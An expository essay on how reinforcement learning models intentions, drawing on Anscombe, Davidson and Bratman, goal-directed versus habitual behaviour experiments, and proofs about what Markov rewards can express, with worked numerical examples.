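# How reinforcement learning represents agents' goals and intentions

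## What an intention is, and the reinforcement learning needed to model one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science, closely tied to psychology and neuroscience, that studies how agents use rewards to learn what to do. The agent may be a person, a rat, a robot or a program. A modeller specifies the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take and the rewards that follow, then works out which way of acting brings in the most reward over time or lets an algorithm find it by trial and error. Researchers use reinforcement learning to build machines and to explain behaviour, and when they explain behaviour they soon refer to goals, plans and intentions.

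The basic mathematics contains none of these, only states, actions, probabilities and numbers. To represent an intention, a modeller has to choose some part of the mathematics to stand for it, and that choice depends on what an intention is. Philosophers have argued about that since the 1950s, and two of their disagreements directly affect a modeller's work. They disagree about whether an intention is a state inside the agent at all, and whether it is more than wanting something and believing that one can get it.

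### One word, three uses

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) began *Intention* with three uses of the word: intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. A woman who intends at breakfast to go to a café that afternoon has an intention for the future, even though she has done nothing about it yet. When she walks down the street at three o'clock, she is acting intentionally, as she would not be if she had slipped on ice and were sliding. She is also walking with the intention of getting a coffee. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has several meanings. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts it with "bank", which does have unrelated meanings. A theory of intention therefore has to explain how the three uses are related.

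Philosophers disagree about whether an account of intention should start from action or from the mind. Anscombe started from intentional action, arguing that what a person actually does is the first thing to consider. She observed that because a person can form an intention and never carry it out, we are tempted to look for intentions only in the mind and to consider action last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most later writers take intending to be a mental state and use it to explain intentional action. A modeller who follows Anscombe will look for intention in the structure of behaviour, while one who follows the majority will look for a variable inside the agent.

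### Davidson: a desire, a belief and a cause

The simplest account of intention uses only wants and beliefs. The American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed it in 1963 and revised it in the 1970s; *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints both papers. He argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a principle, a passing urge) and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair a primary reason, and held that it both causes the action and makes sense of it. Anyone who knows the primary reason knows an intention with which she acted. On this view, "her intention in walking" redescribes the walking in terms of what she wanted and believed, and doesn't refer to anything further in her mind.

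Whether a reason explains an action depends on how the action is described. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He counts these as one action with four descriptions. Wanting the light on is his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, although the two are the same event. False beliefs can also explain actions. A man who boards a plane marked "London" to reach England boards that plane intentionally even if it is bound for London, Ontario, but he does not intentionally board a plane for Ontario.

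Causation is required because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A cook may want a tastier stew and believe that sage would improve it, but drop the sage in because somebody bumped his hand. Causation alone is not enough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. The attitudes must therefore cause the action "in the right way", and there is no agreed account of what the right way is. Davidson expected in 1963 to supply one, but later called the result "incomplete and unsatisfactory".

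Davidson revised the theory to account for a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything towards building it, so there is no action to redescribe in terms of a desire and a belief. He now proposed that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action of some sort is desirable, given everything else the person believes about the future. A desire for something sweet supports only the judgement that eating a candy is good in so far as it is sweet, and the candy may also be poisonous. A person can intend to do something without being confident of success. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten are coming out legible, but if they are, he is making them intentionally. Davidson added that an intention need not be "anything like a resolve or a commitment".

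The American philosopher Michael Bratman found a gap in this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Buridan's ass, an animal standing between two identical bales of hay. If an all-out judgement ranks its object above every alternative, the ass can never form an intention, since neither bale is better. If the judgement ranks its object only as no worse than the alternatives, the ass may intend to eat each bale while knowing that it cannot eat both. Eugene Chislenko has replied that the ass can drift until it stands slightly closer to one bale. That might work for hay, but it does not help with choices such as one between two careers so different that a small improvement in either would not settle the matter.

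### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, so idle doodling still counts as intentional. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully reply "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary. One person can ask another this question, and O'Brien's *Actions and questions* calls Anscombe's approach "strikingly social".

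To avoid a circular definition of "involuntary", Anscombe appealed to knowledge without observation. A man usually knows how his limbs are placed without looking or inferring it from a tingle in the knee. She held that he knows what he is intentionally doing in the same way. When his leg jerks as he falls asleep, he knows without observation that it jerked, but he cannot know what caused it that way. She accepted that people also watch what they do. Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* quotes her comparison with writing, in which the eyes are merely an aid.

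Her example of a shopping list shows how such knowledge differs from a report. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the contents of the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what he did. On this view, an intention sets a standard for the action, whereas a prediction is judged by whether it matches the facts.

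Repeatedly asking "Why?" reveals an order in what a person does. Anscombe imagined a man working the handle of a pump. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the chain of answers runs from moving his arm, to pumping water, to replenishing the house supply. In Anscombe's full story, the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people inside. Each description gives the intention with which he does the thing before it, and all of them describe one action. In another version, he knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this kind of answer does not make an action intentional, though she also asked whether a man can settle what he intends just by what he says. On both her reading and that of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he does not intend to poison the household, but the Stanford Encyclopedia says he still does so intentionally.

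Speaks thinks the definition fails because it excludes some intentional actions and includes some unintentional ones. The man with the carbon copies acts intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding, and a self-deceived person may act intentionally while wrong about why. A dizzy person who falls over may know without observation that she is falling and that dizziness is the cause, yet she does not fall intentionally. Speaks keeps a weaker principle, that anyone who does something intentionally is doing at least one thing she believes she is doing.

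These objections don't affect some features of intention that any formal model has to respect. Anscombe (1981) listed them in a paper first published in 1965 and included in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*. An action is intentional only under some of its true descriptions. The description can be vague. You can intend to put a book down on the table without intending a particular spot, though the book must land in one. A model whose goals were always single, exact future states would misrepresent that intention. Finally, what you intend may not happen.

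### Bratman: intentions as parts of plans

Ordinary speakers distinguish wanting from intending. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, sampled press uses of "intend", "plan" and "decide" and found that 98 per cent concerned something the agent herself would do or be, compared with 63 per cent for "want", "wish" and "hope". They also gave 206 students short stories with the verb missing. When making a large charity donation was the conclusion of Carl's reasoning, 97 per cent chose an intention verb, compared with 43 per cent when the same words described something he still had to think through. These findings suggest that people treat desires as inputs to deliberation and intentions as its results, but they concern the everyday concept, and Malle and Knobe explicitly set aside what intentions themselves are.

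In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) begins by observing that people settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing between options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Once settled, a plan guides later conduct and lets a person coordinate with others and with herself at other times. Bratman argued that desires and beliefs do not do this, so an intention is a distinct kind of state. The book-length version, Bratman (1987), treats intentions as elements of partial plans. For example, someone may decide to spend Saturday in Leeds and leave the choice of train for later.

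A planner tends to keep an intention without reopening the question each time she could. She must also work out how to carry it out, so having settled on Leeds, she must find a way to get there. If she intends an end and believes that some means is necessary, she is irrational unless she also intends the means or gives up the end. Her intentions must also be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Bratman's example is a man who wants to play basketball today and wants to finish his paper today, but knows that he cannot do both. There is nothing wrong with having both desires, but intending both would be a mistake because, given his beliefs, no plan that includes both can succeed.

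Bratman used this demand for consistency to argue against the view that a person intends to do whatever she does intentionally. Suppose someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and each has a target that is hard to hit. The machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and she knows it. Hitting either earns a reward, so it is reasonable to try for both. She hits target 1 through skill, and surely hits it intentionally. If that requires an intention to hit target 1, then by symmetry she also intended to hit target 2, and her intentions were irrational even though her strategy was reasonable. Bratman concluded that she intended neither hit as such. Hugh McCann objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that this multiplies intention-like states and breaks up the unity of the concept; one could instead say that the demand for consistency does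 not always hold. Either way, a modeller cannot treat vigorous pursuit of a target as proof of a plan to reach it.

Philosophers still disagree about why anyone should keep to an intention. Bratman's first answer was pragmatic: people who do so get more of what they want in the long run. But the usefulness of a habit does not obviously make each exercise of it reasonable. If it does, then merely deciding to do something seems to create a reason for doing it, even when the decision was foolish. If it doesn't, someone who sticks to her plan may be acting unreasonably by following a useful rule. Bratman has since argued that coherent plans are also part of governing oneself, which has a value beyond its results. Whatever the right answer, modellers can use his distinction between desire and intention. A desire motivates a person towards an outcome, but an intention settles that she will pursue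 it.

### Markov decision processes and value

The standard formal description of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, a, s')$, the number the agent receives on making that move;
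- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which fixes how much a reward loses in worth for each step of delay.

"Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, refers to the restriction that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Nothing earlier matters unless the modeller has written it into the state.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent receives rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \ldots$ from now on, their discounted sum is

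$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

and the value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of $G$ over everything that might happen if the agent starts in $s$ and follows that policy. Reward and value are easy to confuse. The doorstep of a café pays nothing, but it has a high value, because the coffee is one step away.

Adding up whole futures would be hopeless in any large task. The American mathematician Richard Bellman found a way round this in the 1950s: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. In symbols,

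$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr).$$

For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr).$$

The expression after "max" is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, which researchers write as $Q^*(s,a)$. In each state, an optimal policy picks any action with the highest $Q^*$. An agent can compute these values if it knows the probabilities and rewards. Otherwise, it must learn to estimate them from experience.

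Davidson's account fits this closely, since what the agent wants goes into $R$ and what it believes about the consequences of its actions goes into $P$. But the traveller to London, Ontario chooses using a $P$ that differs from the one that describes where the plane actually goes, so a model of mistaken agents needs two versions of $P$.

### Two cafés on a line

An agent starts in cell 4 of a row of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7. Café A is in cell 1 and café B is in cell 7. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right. Reaching either café gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

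Each café is three steps away, and the payment comes on the third, so two of the steps count as delay and the trip is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Bellman's equation gives the same figure by working outwards from the cafés. Cells 2 and 6 are one step from payment, so each has value 1. Cells 3 and 5 lead to those, and have value 0.9. Cell 4 leads to cells 3 and 5, and has value $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The worth of each single move, with the best moves after it, is then:

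| Cell | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 1 |

In cell 4, going left and going right are both optimal, and so is tossing a coin to choose between them. The rewards and probabilities don't favour either café. The agent is in the position of Buridan's ass, except that a programmer can break the tie with an arbitrary rule such as "if equal, go left". The tie doesn't lower the expected return as long as the agent keeps going in the direction it first takes. An agent that tossed a coin again in every cell would wander back and forth, and its expected return from cell 4 would drop to about 0.52.

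Suppose the agent steps left into cell 3. Another step left is now worth 0.9 and turning back is worth 0.729, so it carries on to A. It does this because A is now nearer, though to someone watching it seems to have made up its mind. The model holds no record that the agent ever picked A, and the values in cell 3 would be exactly the same for an agent that had started there.

### Five tests for a model of intention

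Although the philosophers' accounts disagree, they suggest ways to test whether a model represents an intention. The tests below use Bratman's sense of intention, and each has a simple form on the line.

1. The model should respond to changes in what the agent wants and believes. If A starts to pay only 0.5, the trip there from cell 4 is worth 0.405 against 0.81 for B, and an agent that learns of the change before setting out should go to B. If it has not heard, it may reasonably still go to A. This much Davidson's account already demands, and an agent that fails here may be acting from habit.

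2. It should connect means to ends. Say that A takes only cash and there is a cash machine in cell 3. An agent bound for A should stop at the machine, and should stop there because it is going to A; if it gives up A for B, it should lose interest in the machine as well.

3. It should persist. Let a gust of wind blow the agent from cell 3 back to cell 4 after it has set out for A. Both moves are worth 0.81 again, and the plain MDP agent is as undecided as it was at the start. An agent with an intention would normally head for A again without reopening the question, though it should reopen it on learning that A has closed.

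4. It should exclude incompatible plans. Only the first arrival pays and ends the episode, so the agent cannot visit both cafés. It may go on liking both. What it may not do, having settled on A, is also promise to meet a friend at B.

5. It should separate what the agent intends from what it merely causes. A dog is asleep in cell 3, and the agent knows that walking to A will wake it. Take the dog away. An agent that only wanted coffee walks on exactly as before, while one that meant to wake the dog now has to go and look for it.

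## Testing whether behaviour is goal-directed or habitual

An agent that keeps walking to café A may have worked out, from what it knows about the street and the coffee, that A is worth the trip. Or it may have found coffee there so often that it now turns left out of habit, without considering where the turn leads. A goal explains the behaviour in the first case, but in the second a record of past rewards is enough, and adding a goal to the model would explain nothing more.

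Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. Reinforcement learning has a matching pair of terms. A model-based learner looks ahead, using its own estimates of the transition probabilities and rewards. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and corrects it after each reward $r$, in the simplest case by the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r - Q(s,a)\bigr),$$

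where the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the value. The stored number doesn't record whether the reward was food, money or applause. As long as nothing changes, the two learners can behave identically, so a test has to change something.

### Making the outcome unwanted

The standard test is outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Adams and Dickinson introduced in 1981. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers. A rat learns to press the left lever for pellets of one flavour and the right lever for pellets of another. Then, away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour unwanted, for instance by pairing it with illness. Finally, the rat gets the levers back, but neither delivers anything.

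Experimenters withhold the pellets because otherwise a model-free rat would learn from the first unpleasant mouthful that this lever had become a bad one, and would soon behave like a planner. The second lever is a control, because a rat that was only queasy or discouraged would press both levers less.

Suppose the agent on the line has learned the values in the earlier table, and then discovers somewhere else that A's coffee makes it ill, so that arriving at A is now worth −1. In cell 4, a model-based agent recalculates. A step right is still worth 0.81, but a step left is now worth only $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, because the best move afterwards is to turn round and go to B. The agent therefore goes right. The model-free agent still has 0.81 stored for both directions, so it is as likely as before to head for A. None of its values change until it drinks the coffee there.

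Devaluation changes what the agent wants, while a companion test, contingency degradation, changes what its actions bring about. *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, by Solway and Botvinick, recounts a 1986 experiment by Colwill and Rescorla in which pressing a lever gave rats a preferred food with probability 0.05, and pulling a chain gave them a less preferred food equally often. The experimenters then began to deliver the preferred food with probability 0.05 whatever the rats did. Pressing the lever no longer made that food more likely, and the rats shifted to the chain. Devaluation and contingency degradation correspond, respectively, to the desire and the belief in Davidson's primary reason.

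Both tests need actions with different consequences. In *Agency and goal-directed choice*, Liljeholm (2021) calls the difference between the actions' outcome probabilities "instrumental divergence". If two levers gave the same mixture of flavours, even a perfect planner would have no reason to switch levers when one flavour lost its value, so its behaviour would look habitual.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training. The usual interpretation is that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit. This doesn't always happen, even in animals. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reviews studies in which actions stayed goal-directed despite long training.

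In people, the effect of training has been very hard to find. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 with 31 participants, who pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce it in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. In one of the others, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, after either 2 or 33 practice trials with each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had trained longer were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

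Later, Pool's and Gera's teams also found no effect of training, but most of their participants hardly adjusted to devaluation. The teams concluded that a single day of practice was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of those participants still wanted the snack, since they could take it home and didn't have to eat it on a full stomach.

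Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money. They had 107 students earn diamonds and gold bars, then read a notice that gold would now reduce their pay. One day of training and three days gave similar results (p = 0.166 for the difference in sensitivity). Of the 55 students trained for one day, 31 clearly adjusted their behaviour, compared with 40 of the 52 trained for three days. Habit formation should produce the opposite pattern. Students whose liking for gold had fallen less far below their liking for diamonds changed their behaviour less. This correlation was modest (0.32) and came from an exploratory analysis, but the researchers found the same relation, somewhat weaker, in Pool's and Gera's data.

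Working for a devalued outcome is evidence of habit only if the agent no longer wants that outcome, which the experimenter must establish separately for each individual. The null results also don't show that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people respond habitually when they must answer very fast and flexibly when they have longer to prepare.

### Common and rare transitions

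Devaluation happens once per subject and yields little data. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a choice task that poses a similar problem on every trial. The participant first chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to one second-stage state (red) on 70 per cent of trials and to another (blue) on 30 per cent. Symbol B reverses these probabilities. Each state offers two further options, each with its own chance of paying money, and these chances drift slowly so there is always something to learn.

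The revealing trials are those on which a rare transition leads to a reward. Let everything start at a value of 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.5. The participant chooses A, lands unusually in blue and wins 1. A model-free learner credits the choice it made, so A rises to 0.75, B stays at 0.5, and it picks A again. A model-based learner credits blue, which rises to 0.75, and then asks which symbol usually leads there:

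$$A = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575, \qquad B = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675.$$

It switches to B. Over many trials each learner leaves its own pattern of repeated first choices.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
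| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each and found both patterns at once. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, and the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The effect of reward was positive in 14 of the 17 people, and its interaction with transition type was positive in 10. When the researchers fitted a learner that averages model-based and model-free values, the median weight on the model-based values was 39 per cent. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that neuroscientists had linked to purely model-free learning, also reflected a mixture, in proportions that matched people's choices.

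Akam and colleagues showed by simulation that a model-free learner can produce the same pattern of choices as a planner. Their first imitator uses the end of the last trial as a cue, storing separate values for A and B after "reward in red", "no reward in red" and so on. It gradually learns rules such as "after a reward in blue, choose B". The planner also chooses B after a rare, rewarded trip to blue, but the imitator does not represent where B leads. Their second imitator keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed choice for each state it might favour.

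Subjects have little reason to learn such rules in the original task, where Akam and colleagues found that a well-tuned planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent. But researchers who adapt the task for animals need planning to have an advantage. In a simplified version with clearer differences between good and bad options, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the simple learner on 59.4 per cent. Learners that used the rules to imitate planning also beat the simple learner in this version, so a well-practised animal has good reason to adopt them. One remedy is to reverse the transition probabilities from time to time, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A planner that keeps track of the reversals can cope, but a fixed rule from last reward to next choice stops working.

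The imitators succeed because their states include some history. With a rich enough state, stored values can produce much of the same behaviour as planning. A choice pattern can therefore rule out a particular model-free learner, but not every possible one.

The task can also mislead in the other direction, by making a planner look partly model-free. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions and found that their choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken model of the task can look like a mixture of the two learners. Davidson's traveller on the plane to London, Ontario is also planning, but from a mistaken belief. The 39 per cent is therefore not a safe measure of how much of human choice is planned.

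### Working backwards from reward

Neither test shows how a planner finds its plan. The obvious method is to predict the reward from each possible policy and choose the best. Solway and Botvinick proposed in 2012 that the brain instead assumes reward has occurred and infers which policy would best explain it, much as the visual system infers a scene from an image.

To make this work they treat reward as an event that either happens ($\hat r = 1$) or does not, and encode the size of a reward as the probability of that event:

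$$p(\hat r = 1 \mid s') = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R(s')}{R_{\max}} + 1\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or punishment in absolute size. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a policy, on the assumption of reward:

$$p(\pi \mid s, \hat r = 1) \propto p(\hat r = 1 \mid s, \pi)\, p(\pi).$$

In Solway and Botvinick's example, a rat's left lever gives a food worth 2 and its right lever a food worth 1. These values are converted to probabilities of 1 and 0.75. The rat starts with no preference, so each lever also has a starting probability of 0.5. Multiplying each lever's two probabilities gives 0.5 for left and 0.375 for right, and dividing by their sum gives 0.57 and 0.43. The calculation repeats from these new starting probabilities, and left rises to 0.64, then 0.70, and eventually towards 1. To simulate devaluation, they cut the value of the left-hand food from 2 to 0,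 and the preference reversed.

The model must repeat its calculation when a plan has several steps. In one maze, a left turn leads to a choice between cheese worth 4 and nothing, and a right turn leads to a choice between carrots worth 3 and water worth 2. Before the rat's second turn is decided, left is worth 2 on average and right is worth 2.5, so the model favours right. As the best second turns become clearer, the value of left approaches 4 and the value of right approaches 3, and the model switches to left. Solway and Botvinick predicted that people would do worse than chance in such cases if they had to choose quickly.

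Solway and Botvinick's model ends up making the same choices as an ordinary planner, so devaluation cannot distinguish the two, and some standard planning methods might show the same early swing. A more distinctive prediction is that an agent that reasons from the assumption of reward will overestimate the chances of good outcomes while it deliberates. In one simulation, it gave a probability of 0.08 to an outcome whose true probability was 0.05. The agent somewhat resembles Bratman's planner, who takes going to Leeds as settled and looks for a means of getting there. But the agent assumes reward in general rather than a particular outcome, and the model does not preserve that assumption after the decision.

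### How a goal can create a reward

So far the rewards have been food, money or points. People also work for outcomes that had no value until they adopted a goal, such as filling in the last word of a crossword.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, represented this by adding a second reward for success:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \omega\, r_{\text{goal}} + (1-\omega)\, r_{\text{outside}},$$

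where $r_{\text{goal}}$ is 1 if the person got the best outcome available and 0 otherwise. With $\omega = 0.5$, a result of 0 points is worth 0.5 to someone who could have lost a point, and nothing to someone who could have won one.

The formula helps explain an odd result in earlier data from 800 people. They had learned about one option that paid 10 points a quarter of the time, always paired with a better option, and another that paid 1 point three quarters of the time, always paired with a worse one. When the two later appeared together, people chose the first only 42 per cent of the time, although it paid 2.5 points on average and the second paid 0.75. Under the formula, this is because the second option had counted as success during learning. A rival theory, that people rescale each reward to the range on offer, makes similar predictions. In these data, the goal model best described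 about 34 per cent of people and rescaling 19 per cent, with other models best describing the rest. The goal model also did better in a new preregistered experiment and its replication.

In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) used outcomes with no prior value. Students learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct response earned a point. In others, each trial began by showing an abstract image labelled as the goal. A correct response then produced that image, and a wrong response produced a different one. People learned from the images, but less well than from points, even when a block had only one goal image (54 participants, d = 0.41, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The more goal images a block contained, the worse they learned, although they only needed to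 remember one at a time.

Molinaro and Collins suggest that people hold goals in working memory, which leaves less of it for learning, until they find a short rule that identifies success. They call this reward function compression. In a second experiment with 51 participants, every block had four goal images. In some blocks a single feature identified all four (for example, all were filled in), while in others participants had to combine shape, colour and fill. Participants learned better with the simple rule (d = 0.54). They were also much better at recognising goal images in those blocks (d = 1.40), but the advantage in learning remained after the researchers controlled for recognition errors. The experiments do not establish how people arrive at the rule, and all the participants were undergraduates.

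A modeller therefore cannot always treat $R$ as a fixed property of the environment. It may have to depend on the agent's current goal, which the model must then represent separately as a target state, a set of features or a formula. This freedom is risky because a modeller can invent a goal that would make almost any behaviour rewarding. Molinaro and Collins avoided this problem in the 2026 experiments by telling people what the goal was.

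### Planning afresh at every step

An agent can pass all these tests without holding an intention for more than a moment. Liljeholm describes a model-based agent as one that recombines its transition probabilities with the current rewards at each choice point. This is why it responds so well to devaluation, and also why the agent was undecided again after the wind blew it back to cell 4.

If such an agent starts in cell 4 when the reward is 1.1 at A and 1 at B, it steps left. In cell 3 it receives an update that the reward at B is now 1.5. Going on to A is worth 0.99 and going back to B is worth 1.09, so it turns round. When it reaches cell 4, it receives another update that the reward at A has risen to 1.6, and it turns left again. Each move is the best available given the latest information, and the agent would pass a devaluation test. But if the rewards kept changing like this, it could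 go back and forth indefinitely without reaching A or B.

People seem to behave differently. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes experiments in which participants planned a route to one of two equally distant targets, and a disruption then moved them closer to the other. They typically kept to their original target, even though switching would have been quicker.

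## Choosing a representation of the goal

Someone who keeps to her original target after a disruption must have some record of it, and a modeller has to decide what form that record takes. Suppose the goal is coffee at A. The modeller can write it as a reward of 1 for entering cell 1, as a label that the policy receives along with the agent's position, as a formula such as "eventually at A", or as a program that scores a record of what the agent did. The choice makes little difference for this goal, but it matters when a goal involves order, memory or counting, when the agent has several goals, or when rewards are so rare that the agent struggles to learn.

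### The reward hypothesis

Most of reinforcement learning uses reward functions. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. Rewards are convenient because Bellman's equation applies to them directly and because they can be added together. Adding a reward for A to a reward for B gives the original task on the line, where either café will do. But addition always produces a trade-off, so a modeller who wants an agent to value both speed and safety has to decide how many minutes saved would make up for an accident.

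Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis by imagining a designer who must convey a task to a learner through reward alone. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind of description, they proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current step. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies do this, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

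A smaller case is easy to prove. A woman eats lunch and dinner in turn, and has fish or meat at each. She wants one of each every day and doesn't mind which comes first. There are two states and two actions, and what she eats has no effect on which meal comes next. Write FM for the policy of fish at lunch and meat at dinner, and so on. Let $d_L$ and $d_D$ be the total discounted weight of all the lunches and all the dinners ahead of her. These are the same for every policy, because her choices don't affect the sequence of meals. The four policies are then worth

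$$V_{FM} = d_L R(L,F) + d_D R(D,M), \qquad V_{MF} = d_L R(L,M) + d_D R(D,F),$$
$$V_{FF} = d_L R(L,F) + d_D R(D,F), \qquad V_{MM} = d_L R(L,M) + d_D R(D,M).$$

Adding the first pair gives the same four terms as adding the second pair, so

$$V_{FM} + V_{MF} = V_{FF} + V_{MM}.$$

If both mixed policies were worth more than both uniform ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no choice of rewards or discount factor can produce the ranking she wants. With a discount factor of 0.9 and lunch first, $d_L$ is about 5.26 and $d_D$ about 4.74. A reward of 1 for fish at lunch and 1 for meat at dinner makes FM worth 10 but MF worth 0, below FF at 5.26 and MM at 4.74.

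Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could express each set. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But Alice has to know the environment to use it, because even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

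Including the woman's last meal in the state solves her problem, since she can then receive 1 for eating something different. Another solution is to use more than one reward. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of several rewards. Here, one reward could count fish and another meat. Requiring each discounted total to reach 4.7 selects exactly FM and MF.

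### When a single reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Their first four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

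- completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent;
- transitivity: its preferences do not run in a circle;
- independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better;
- continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These guarantee a utility for each whole history, but the reward for a step might still depend on everything before it. A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. Putting the same experience $t$ in front of two possible futures may weaken the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ with

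$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $u$ is utility and $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed in front.

The woman who likes variety breaks the fifth condition because her preference between the same two dinners depends on what she ate for lunch. She prefers meat if she had fish, and fish if she had meat. The person choosing between two very different careers breaks completeness. She doesn't prefer either career to the other, but she isn't indifferent between them, since a small improvement in one doesn't settle her choice.

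Goals with a hard limit can break independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service with an average accident risk of at most 1 in 1,000. One route saves 20 minutes at a risk of 2 in 1,000, and another saves 5 minutes at a risk of 1 in 1,000. The company must choose the slower route. Now suppose customers cancel half their bookings, and a cancelled trip carries no risk. The faster route now averages a risk of 1 in 1,000 per booking and saves an average of 10 minutes, while the slower one saves 2.5, so the company switches to the faster route. Adding the same chance of cancellation to both options has reversed their order.

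The theorem shows that the hypothesis requires the five conditions, but not that people's goals meet them. Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. That is awkward for a model of intention, because plans often cover situations that never arise. Someone who plans to try B if A is closed has a different plan from someone who would go home instead, even if A never closes.

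### Giving the policy its goal

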